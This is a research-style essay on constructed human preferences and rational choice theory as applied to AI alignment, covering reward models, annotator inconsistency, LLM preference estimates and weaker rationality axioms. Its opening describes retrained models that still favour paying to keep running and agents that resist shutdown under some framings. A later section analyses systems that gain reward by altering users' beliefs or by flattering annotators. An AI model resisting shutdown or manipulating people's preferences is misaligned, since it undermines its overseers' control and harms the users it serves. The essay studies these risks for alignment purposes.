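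This design could have the problem Bales describes in his penny example. If the priority also applies to risks, the agent will sacrifice any amount of useful work to make disobedience one trillionth less likely. It might spend all its time checking that its shutdown button works. Designers could apply the priority only to obeying instructions the agent has already received, but then the agent would have no special reason to make sure that future instructions reach it.

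### Does the human evidence apply to designed agents?

Experiments on constructed preferences show how people choose with limited attention and memory. They do not show what preferences an artificial agent should have, because designers partly choose an agent's preferences and can choose different ones for different purposes. For example, complete preferences over sums of money are useful in an agent that buys supplies, even if that agent would be safer without a preference about how long it keeps running.

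But designers cannot simply write these preferences down, so they reward an agent's behaviour in some situations and hope that it carries over to others. This is risky because experiments on people show that a preference that appears when a question is asked one way may disappear when it is asked another way.

The four retrained language models, for example, varied their choices when they had to pick a short or a long run, which suggests that they had no preference between the two. But when they could pay to make a long run more likely, most of their answers still favoured paying. Thornley's proof rules out this combination for agents that fully meet his conditions. The training may have taught the models to vary their answers to the first type of question without removing the preference that affects their answers to the second.

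For safety, consistency across formats may therefore matter more than any of the four axioms. An agent is dangerous if it accepts shutdown when that option is listed first but resists when it is listed second, even if its preferences satisfy all four axioms in each format.

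## What should AI systems learn from preferences that people construct when asked?

When designers cannot write down what an AI system should prefer, they usually train it on people's judgements. If people form those judgements while answering a question, the system may learn the question's effects on their answers as well as what they care about.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

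Language models usually learn from people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a reward model to human annotators' choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it turns the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B:

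P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If A and B have equal scores, people should pick A half the time. They should pick A 73% of the time if it scores one point more than B, and 88% of the time if it scores two points more. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

The formula assumes that each answer to a prompt has one stable score, however it is shown to annotators, and treats choices of the lower-scoring answer as noise. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) goes further and assumes that human feedback satisfies all four expected-utility axioms. It also asks annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. A price carries more information than a choice, but the experiments with bets suggest that the prices people give may conflict with their choices.

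Suppose that 80% of annotators pick answer A under one presentation and 30% pick it under another. The score gap that fits each result is the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A:

| Data | Share picking A | Score gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| First presentation | 80% | ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 |
| Second presentation | 30% | ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 |
| Both, pooled equally | 55% | ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 |

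The pooled score is wrong by 25 percentage points for each presentation. More data would make the estimate of 0.20 more precise but would not bring it closer to either 1.39 or −0.85. The result also depends on the share of annotators who see each presentation. If only a fifth see the first, people pick A 40% of the time overall and the gap becomes −0.41, so the system learns to favour B even though people's preferences under each presentation are the same as before.

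Whether pooling is a mistake depends on why the presentation matters. If the two versions differ only in which answer comes first, averaging the choices is a reasonable way to cancel the effect of position. But if one version describes the user as a beginner and the other as an expert, both sets of choices may be right, and the reward model needs the user's level of expertise as an input. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a reward model trained on preferences that differ between contexts or groups can act as a hidden rule for weighing those preferences against each other. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

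### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers.

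They divide answers into four types and propose a different remedy for each. The examples are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same chatbot answer on different occasions:

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Absent attitude: the person has no opinion but answers anyway | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
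| Measurement artefact: the score reflects a fault in the task or a misreading | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve disagreements between people |

The difference between the first two types matters most here. The neutral reply about West could seem balanced or evasive, and either is a sensible reason for a score. An AI system can therefore learn something about what the annotator values from her two scores, even if neither is her settled view, but it can learn almost nothing from her scores for a greeting.

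To tell the types apart, developers can repeat some items in a later session, reword others, vary the order and compare answers to related questions. These checks miss differences in how annotators interpret a word. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will be consistent, but averaging their scores mixes answers to two different questions. To detect this, developers would have to ask annotators what they think the word means, or analyse whether groups use it differently.

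The examples come from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to absent attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts reflect the researchers' interpretation of unstable ratings and don't measure how common each type is among all ratings. The researchers also used the content to classify the cases, so an unstable rating of a greeting counted as an absent attitude almost by definition.

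In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers call this a constructed preference, but the annotator may not have realised that the second request was dangerous. In that case, the wording changed the annotator's belief about the danger, and a short technical explanation would be better than giving the ratings less weight.

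Discarding the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency does not cancel out. However, someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 is also very consistent, so the filter may select strict annotators as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the filter produces better reward models.

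A defender of current methods could add parameters to the Bradley–Terry formula for each annotator and prompt. The researchers accept that this is possible, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They reply that developers with a better description of the variation would still not know whether to discard an answer, reword the question or keep both answers. They are right, and the 80% and 30% above raise the same difficulty. Full checks would be expensive, but repeating a small share of the items would at least show where the problem is worst.

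### When a model answers for the person

Some developers replace the annotator with a language model. For example, a user describes what she wants from a flight, the model estimates how much she would pay for each available flight, and a program uses the estimates to choose one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates agree with each other.

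Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A and $350 for flight B. If A costs $360 and B costs $300, she should choose B, because it is worth $50 more than its price to her, while A is worth $40 more. B's price would have to rise by $10 to make her indifferent. The researchers asked models for this price change directly, in a separate session. An answer of minus $20 would mean that B must become $20 cheaper to make her indifferent, so a program that relied on that answer would book A.

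They tested six models on flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of a user's preferences for each category, and asked every question 15 times. For each model and description, they searched for the dollar values that best fitted the model's average answers, then tested whether chance could explain the remaining errors. Five models failed this test for all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four. The average error was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

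The table shows how the two ways of asking compared across 48 pairs of offers:

| Model | The two estimates clearly differed | They clearly favoured different offers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen's low figures do not necessarily mean that it was more consistent. Its average error for hotels was the largest of the six, and noisy answers make a real difference harder to detect. The researchers also compared direct estimates with the sum of two smaller steps, such as from A to an intermediate offer and from there to B. The two results differed in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but the gap was rarely large enough to reverse a choice.

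The test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which may be false for a user on a tight budget. It also involved no real users, so it cannot show which estimate was closer to what someone wanted, or whether people would have been more consistent. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model's estimates against human judgements where possible. Using a model in place of a person saves effort, but the answers still depend on how the question is asked.

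### Satisfying people by changing what they want

A system that talks to someone every day can also influence her later preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can give a system an incentive to change people's preferences.

In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He would score the first one −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time breaks even after two rounds and is 100 points ahead after three, so it does best by converting him. Bob is satisfied from the second round on, so the problem does not show in his later ratings.

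The researchers prove a more general result for cases where a person can have two sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. If influencing the person leads to a higher average score in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by influencing her. A shorter planning horizon does not always help, because clickbait can raise a user's score immediately and reduce her trust only later.

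Using only the person's original preferences fails too. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. A system that follows this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate. And if Bob had been a believer at the start, the system would try to keep him one even if he began to have doubts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find a serious problem with each:

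| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Their preferences at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| Their preferences at the start | It may lock them in, or lead to a life the person later rejects |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | It cannot help them improve on those preferences |
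| Their preferences at each moment, without altering how these would have developed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their preferences now, ignoring the future | It may still use clickbait, and is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, as in preference purification |
| Every set they could come to have, each at least as well as by doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

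In standard training on human feedback, annotators judge an answer after reading it, so a system can score well by persuading them with flattery or a confident tone. A system may not find or use every opportunity this incentive creates. Still, high ratings are weak evidence that a system has served people well if it also helped form the standards behind those ratings.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence preferences and ask which kinds of influence to allow. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw altered the emotions they expressed. This shows that a platform can affect people on a large scale, but not that it changed what they valued.

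In their proposal, preferences have several layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it does not create too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a habit that undermines a long-term goal.
- Reflective endorsement: the person does not reject what happened when she looks back on it.
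- Bounded influence: her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system does not worsen factual errors that affect what she wants.
- Empowerment: when the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

Bob's case shows why one constraint is not enough. Once he believes the conspiracy theories, he approves of having seen them, so reflective endorsement alone would permit his conversion. Bounded influence or epistemic integrity could rule it out. The proposal also covers framing, because it counts how a system presents options, as well as what the system does, as a separate source of influence.

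Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, because a student should end up with different interests from those she would have had without a tutor. For someone with an addiction, the way her preferences would develop without intervention may itself be the harm. Designers therefore still have to decide which changes are improvements. They would also have to infer a person's layers of preference from her behaviour and answers, which vary with context. The constraints are useful as a list of harms to check for, but nobody can yet simply train a system to obey them.

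### Imposing agreed axioms

Developers could instead stop treating people's observed choices as the standard. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that people are better at agreeing on rational principles than at following them, so a system trained to match their choices will copy their oversights. Such systems also influence the people they are trained on, for example when a chatbot's earlier answers anchor later judgements. The researchers therefore want developers to state principles in advance and build them into data collection.

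The main example is transitivity. After each answer, the program works out which other preferences follow and doesn't ask about them. If someone says she prefers A to B and B to C, it records that she prefers A to C. She answers fewer questions, and her final ranking cannot contain a cycle.

The method works well if she has a stable ranking and might slip on the last question. It works badly for someone like the participants who chose between sound systems, where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A:

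| First two questions | Recorded without asking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, then B or C | A ≻ C | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| B or C, then C or A | B ≻ A | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| C or A, then A or B | C ≻ B | C ≻ A ≻ B |

Any of the three systems can rank first, depending on the order of the questions. The program has hidden the conflict without resolving it, much as participants in the noise experiments gave orderly prices that all depended on an arbitrary first number. A better program would occasionally ask the skipped question and show the person any conflict, as researchers did in the experiments on reflection.

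Imposing transitivity on a standard reward model also changes little, because its scores are transitive whatever the annotators choose. Failures of invariance, where annotators answer differently when the same choice is presented differently, matter more here. Developers could address these failures directly by requiring the model to give equivalent presentations the same score, but they would first have to decide which presentations are equivalent and which of the conflicting answers to keep.

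Rodemann and colleagues compared two methods of generating text with GPT2-XL, an older language model. One scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the other on a measure that combines coherence and variety. Human evaluators preferred the second method, by 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency. This is a good reason not to equate quality with imitation. It is weaker support for replacing observed preferences with axioms, since the measure of coherence and variety is not an axiom of rational choice and the researchers used human preferences to show that it was the better measure.

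### Replacing preferences with values or roles

Other critics want to change what AI systems learn. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. The reviewers judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined values. Some judgements were difficult, and two reviewers of the same paper agreed about 86% of the time on the first question and 75% on the second.

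*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences result from more basic evaluations. A person first evaluates her options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness. She then weighs these standards against each other as far as she can in that context, and finally decides. A reward model learns from her decision but not her reasons, so it may predict badly when a new situation calls for weighing the standards differently. It also cannot represent a case where she finds no way to weigh the standards and leaves the options unranked.

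Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or checking maths homework, where people know roughly how to trade one thing for another. For broader systems, an obvious improvement is to give the reward model the context as well as the answer, so that it could store both 1.39 and −0.85 instead of 0.20. But a system that adds up its rewards across contexts would gain by moving users into the contexts with the highest rewards, for example by persuading them to ask for easier tasks. To prevent this, the system could have no preference between different sequences of contexts, just as Thornley's agents have no preference between short and long runs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is unclear how to train systems this way at scale.

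Their main proposal is to judge a general assistant by the norms of its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her some. An assistant meant to satisfy her preferences must work out which request expresses them. An assistant following a norm might remind her of the earlier request and then order the food. People could adopt this norm, or a stricter one, without first working out what Alice really wants.

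This is an attractive way to handle conflicts that preferences do not settle, but people's judgements about norms can be constructed too. The PluriHarms annotators were rating harm rather than their own preferences, and their scores still changed with the wording. Public discussion might make such judgements more stable, but it might also produce a compromise that depends on who set the agenda.

A further problem with written principles is that they can leave the right response undetermined, according to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). If a student asks for exam answers, an assistant told to "be helpful" could give them, refuse, or explain the ideas without solving the questions. The paper also objects to corrected or "laundered" preferences, because deciding which influences to remove already requires a view about what is good for people.

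Some researchers recommend "thick models of value", which record why something matters and how it relates to other values. In one method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, rather than collecting slogans for or against abortion.

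This could produce reasons that apply to more than one case. But an interviewer can influence people's answers, and Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that long conversations make it hard to separate users' own views from a model's suggestions. They describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few working systems. Kanwal and Tran add that it lacks a mechanism for training systems to respect the values it records.

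People's general statements about what they value may not predict their judgements either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 PRISM participants who had said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them before rating 29,347 responses. These priorities did little to predict which features earned higher ratings. Written comments were more useful. Participants who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more.

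This favours asking for specific reasons close to the choice itself. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that does something similar. After someone chooses between two options, the system states what the choice seems to imply about her preferences. She can accept, remove or reclassify each inference, and the system uses her corrections to estimate what she wants. Some people may accept a plausible inference they had never thought of, so developers would still need to repeat the questions later.

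Specific reasons would also help interpret the choices of the annotators who picked answer A 80% of the time under one presentation and 30% under the other. If they explain that A suits beginners and B suits experts, the system should find out whether the user is a beginner or an expert. If they can't explain the difference, their answers don't determine what the system should do, and the developers have to choose a rule, such as offering both answers. The developers should present that rule as their own decision, as the cafeteria director should when she puts the fruit in front.

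## Which weaker standards of rational choice remain?

No single utility function fits the choices of someone whose ranking of options changes with the context. She may still meet a weaker standard that omits part of expected-utility theory but rules out some choices.

Suppose a woman buying a bicycle scores three models out of ten for quality and for cheapness, but the weight she gives each criterion depends on where she shops. She gives quality a weight of 0.3 and cheapness 0.7 on a website that lists models by price, but gives quality 0.6 and cheapness 0.4 in a specialist shop.

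| Model | Quality | Cheapness | Overall score online | Overall score in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

She prefers Y online and X in the shop. This change could be dynamically coherent if she had learned something about bicycles in the shop, so we assume she learned nothing there. We also assume that her overall scores are utilities, so in each context she values a lottery at its expected score.

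### Avoiding dominated options

The weakest standard is never to choose a dominated option. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters to the agent and better in at least one. This standard requires none of the four axioms, but it rules out Z, because X and Y are each better and cheaper than Z. The buyer meets this standard in both places.

A critic could object that dominance rules out very little. A buyer may choose either of two undominated options, X or Y, for any reason, or keep paying to exchange one for the other. A defender can accept this and treat dominance as a minimum standard, since people who disagree about how to weigh quality against price can still agree to reject a dominated option, Z.

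Dominance is harder to apply when there is risk. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raises a puzzle that also applies to the buyer. A dealer tosses a coin to decide which of two crates will hold X and which will hold Y, then tapes $5 to the left crate. The buyer has no settled preference between X and Y, and $5 is too little to give her one. Both crates offer the same chance of each bicycle, so it seems she should take the one with the money. Yet however the coin landed, she does not prefer the bicycle in the left crate plus $5 to the bicycle in the right crate.

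Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she should take the money. Their principle, stochastic dominance, requires people to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. They reject statewise maximality, which would let her decline the $5 because she is certain not to end up with something she likes less.

### Avoiding cycles

A stronger standard forbids any series of strict preferences that returns to its starting point:

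A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … ≻ Aₙ ≻ A₁

Requiring only that strict preferences form no cycles gives up completeness, independence, continuity and part of transitivity. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar violates transitivity, but her strict preferences do not form a cycle. Without cycles, any finite menu contains at least one option such that the agent prefers no other option to it. If every option had a better one, the agent could keep moving to something better until she completed a cycle by returning to an option she had already left.

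The buyer's ranking has no cycle online (Y ≻ X ≻ Z) or in the shop (X ≻ Y ≻ Z), but combining the two rankings produces a two-step cycle, X ≻ Y ≻ X. Like the laptop shopper, she may therefore pay to exchange Y for X in the shop and then pay to change back at home.

She can avoid the cycle by counting only the preferences she has in both places. X and Y are then unranked, so none of her preferences requires her to pay for either exchange. If she also follows the rule about declined options from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, she will not pay to get Y back.

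### Counting only unanimous preferences

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot rank every pair of options. He looked for a utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the person prefers A to B. A may also have the higher expected utility when the person has no preference between them. For example, a weight of 0.5 on quality gives X a score of 6, Y a score of 5.5 and Z a score of 3. These scores match the buyer's stable preferences for X and Y over Z, but they also rank X above Y, although she has no stable preference between those two.

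A set of utility functions can represent the gap as well. If U is the set:

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in U

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that such a set exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy the other standard axioms, under a technical condition that always holds when the number of prizes is finite. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) shows that the set can be chosen so that every function in it is of Aumann's kind.

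For the buyer, U contains her online function and her shop function. Both rank X and Y above Z, but they disagree about which of X and Y is better. She therefore meets this standard if she treats X and Y as unranked, as Thornley's agents treat short and long runs. The standard gives up only completeness, so it still restricts her choices between lotteries. She must prefer a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Z and take the crate with the $5, because both functions give these options the higher expected utility.

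Unanimity can also require her to prefer a gamble to a sure option even when she prefers neither of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose a fourth model, V, scores 5.5 for both quality and cheapness, and therefore 5.5 overall both online and in the shop. She cannot rank V against X or Y. But a coin toss between X and Y has an average score of 5.65 online and 5.8 in the shop. The toss scores higher than V under both functions, so she must prefer it to V.

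This violates a principle that Tarsney, Lederman and Spears hold in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*: one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. They use this principle, together with another about lotteries that affect several people, to argue against many kinds of incompleteness in what is good for people.

The buyer can reply that the toss offers a larger possible gain than loss under both of her functions. By her online scores, she could gain 0.6 (if she gets Y) or lose 0.3 (if she gets X). By her shop scores, she could gain 0.9 (if she gets X) or lose 0.3 (if she gets Y). The larger possible gain is a good reason to prefer the toss, even though the bicycle that would be the gain depends on the function. Someone who still finds the principle compelling could keep incomplete preferences and give up independence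 instead.

Preferences can satisfy independence even without being transitive. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, show that a form of expected-utility representation exists for any preferences that satisfy independence, provided the person regards each lottery as at least as good as itself. This result covers cyclic preferences, which independence alone does not rule out.

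### Do incomplete preferences give any guidance?

The buyer has to choose one bicycle, and knowing that X and Y are unranked is not enough for her to decide which. Critics of incomplete preferences see this as a serious failing in a theory meant to guide choice.

Her preferences still rule out Z and imply what would settle the choice. If a discount raised X's cheapness from 4 to 5, X would score 5.9 online, still less than Y's 6.1. If a larger discount raised it to 6, X would score 6.6 online and 7.2 in the shop, and she would prefer it to Y in both places. So she knows it is worth asking for a large discount.

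When no new information is available, she needs a further rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which permits an option only if it is best by at least one of her functions. This rule permits X and Y but not V, which is never best. A less strict rule forbids an option only if another is better by every function. It permits V until someone offers her the coin toss.

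*Hard Choices Made Harder* uses Hare's puzzle to prove that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can meet all of a handful of conditions that each seem plausible. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley is more optimistic. He argues that such people can choose rationally over a series of decisions, but that what they may choose does not follow from their preferences as simply as theorists usually assume.

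A more practical worry is that other people will settle the choices that a person's incomplete preferences leave open. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) objects to nudging because people often have no settled rate for trading one value against another. A shop that puts one option in the window may decide the matter for the buyer. But the shop would also influence her if she believed her preferences were complete, and she is more likely to be on her guard if she knows they are not.

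### Is a set of utilities just as unrealistic as one?

Exact limits of 0.3 and 0.6 on the buyer's weight may seem no more realistic than a single weight of 0.45. If people construct their preferences, they presumably construct the limits of their indecision too.

The set's exact limits are a problem only if the set is supposed to describe something in the buyer's mind. Buchak explains in a handbook chapter on decision theory that some theorists regard utility as something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, while others regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences.

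Theorists can also derive the set from a person's choices, as they do with a single function. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Supplement to "Caution and Reference Effects"*, start with a person's ordinary ranking, ≽, and define a stricter one, ≽′, which keeps only the preferences that survive every mixture:

p ≽′ q if and only if λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ above 0 and up to 1

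They then represent the stricter ranking with a set of utility functions. For example, one option is $500,000 for certain and another is a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000. Someone with Allais preferences prefers the first when each is mixed with an 89% chance of $500,000, but the second when each is mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. The stricter ranking therefore leaves these two options unranked. Testing every mixture would take infinitely many questions, but so would measuring a single utility function exactly.

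The exact limits of the set of weights often make no difference. X and Y score equally when quality has a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. As long as the buyer's weight is sometimes clearly below this and sometimes clearly above it, X and Y are unranked, whether the limits are 0.3 and 0.6 or 0.25 and 0.7. She prefers both to Z at any weight. A single weight of 0.45 would rank X above Y, and a small measurement error could reverse that ranking. The set is still an idealisation, but conclusions drawn from it depend less on precision that she doesn't have.

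### What she can justify and what she must decide

The buyer can explain to anyone why she rejects Z, but she has to choose between X and Y without an equally good argument. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) models this difference with two rankings for the same person. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong.

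Gilboa and colleagues model choice under uncertain beliefs. Suppose someone has no idea how likely rain is. One bet pays $1 if it rains, and another pays $1 if it stays dry. She cannot justify preferring either, so her objective ranking leaves them unranked. If she has to decide, her subjective ranking may treat them as equally good. But combining half of each bet would pay 50 cents whatever the weather, and she might reasonably prefer that to either whole bet. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good bets to be just as good as either one. Gilboa and colleagues therefore keep independence for the objective ranking and give up completeness. For the subjective ranking, they keep completeness and require independence only for mixtures with options whose payoffs don't depend on the weather.

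Two conditions connect the rankings:

- Consistency: if one option is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if she cannot justify the claim that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain one, she subjectively regards the certain one as at least as good.

Together with the other axioms, these conditions imply that the objective and subjective rankings come from the same utility function and the same set of probabilities. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. The subjective ranking compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set.

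The same rule applies to the bicycles if the buyer's two weights replace the set of probabilities. X and Y each have a lowest score of 5.2, so she is subjectively indifferent between them. The lowest score is 5.5 for V and 5.65 for the coin toss, so she prefers either of these to X or Y.

Many people find it unreasonable to judge an option only by its worst case. Gilboa and colleagues accept that Caution is demanding and discuss ways to relax it. One alternative also gives some weight to each option's best case. This would favour X, because its highest score is 6.4 and Y's is 6.1.

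A further problem is that the bicycle buyer has two utility functions with no common scale, whereas the original model applies one utility function throughout and varies only the probabilities. Adding 1 to all her shop scores would not change her preferences in the shop, but it would raise Y's lowest score to 6.1 and leave X's at 5.2, so she would no longer be indifferent between them. She could solve this by comparing sums of money, such as the lowest price at which she would give up each bicycle in each place, if she can state such prices reliably.

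Strictly, she should also have the same subjective ranking everywhere. Gilboa and colleagues mention the economist Klaus Nehring's more flexible idea that context can determine how a person fills the gaps in an incomplete ranking. She may then choose Y online and X in the shop, as long as she never goes against a preference she can justify. This suits constructed preferences well, since she has to defend only the part of her ranking that does not depend on where she is.

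### Consistency within a bounded problem

An agent can also keep all four axioms but apply them to one problem at a time. She decides in advance which options and circumstances belong to the problem and uses one utility function for all of it, though she may use a different function for another problem. She gives up only the assumption that a single ranking covers every problem. *Expected Utility with Multiple Priors* describes a related model, in which expected utility holds within each of several sets of options but the utility function can differ between sets. The functions in that model combine into one overall ranking, whereas the buyer's functions do not.

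Expected-utility theory is well suited to bounded problems. Buchak (2017) explains in *Replies to Commentators* that, under this theory, a smaller gamble contributes the same value to every larger gamble that contains it. The agent can therefore calculate a prize's value once and reuse that figure, even if the prize's real value depends on later events.

The difficulty is deciding where a problem ends. If every choice counts as a separate problem, nobody is ever inconsistent. Boundaries that are too narrow can also be costly. Suppose the buyer needs two bicycles, one for herself and one for her daughter, and cares about the total quality and cheapness of the pair. She orders one online and buys the other in the shop, and each seller offers her an upgrade:

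| Offer | Quality | Cheapness | Change in her score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | +2 | −1.0 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.10 | Declines |
| In the shop | +1 | −1.4 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.4 = +0.04 | Accepts |

She gains one point of quality and loses 1.4 points of cheapness. If she had accepted the online offer and declined the other, she would have gained two points of quality and lost only one of cheapness. Each decision makes sense given her weights at the time, but together they leave her worse off on both criteria than the alternative would have.

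This example also suggests that choices belong in one problem when they draw on the same budget or serve the same goal, and that she should settle on a weight before she makes any of them. Almost any weight would do, because any fixed weight would have prevented this loss. All of a person's choices eventually compete for the same money and time, but working out a lifelong exchange rate between bicycles and everything else would take far more effort than it could save her.

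### Relaxing independence

Other theories keep a complete and transitive ranking and weaken independence. The best-known recent one is Lara Buchak's, which adds a person's attitude to risk to her utilities and beliefs. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, orders a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and calculates its risk-weighted expected utility:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

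Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ, and r is a risk function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The person starts with the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement weighted by r(Pᵢ), which reflects how much its probability matters to her. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Buchak's example is a man choosing between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. With r(p) = p, and then with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth:

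- EU = 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01
- REU = 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

Someone who maximises expected utility joins the start-up, and the more cautious man takes the stable job.

The same risk function can produce the Allais choices. Suppose that prizes of $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1 is then worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. A person with these values chooses Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage first did, and explaining those choices does not require redescribing the outcomes.

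Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, explains that Buchak regards maximising expected utility as sufficient but not necessary for rational preferences. Her theory still forbids cyclic preferences and choosing an option when another does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all others.

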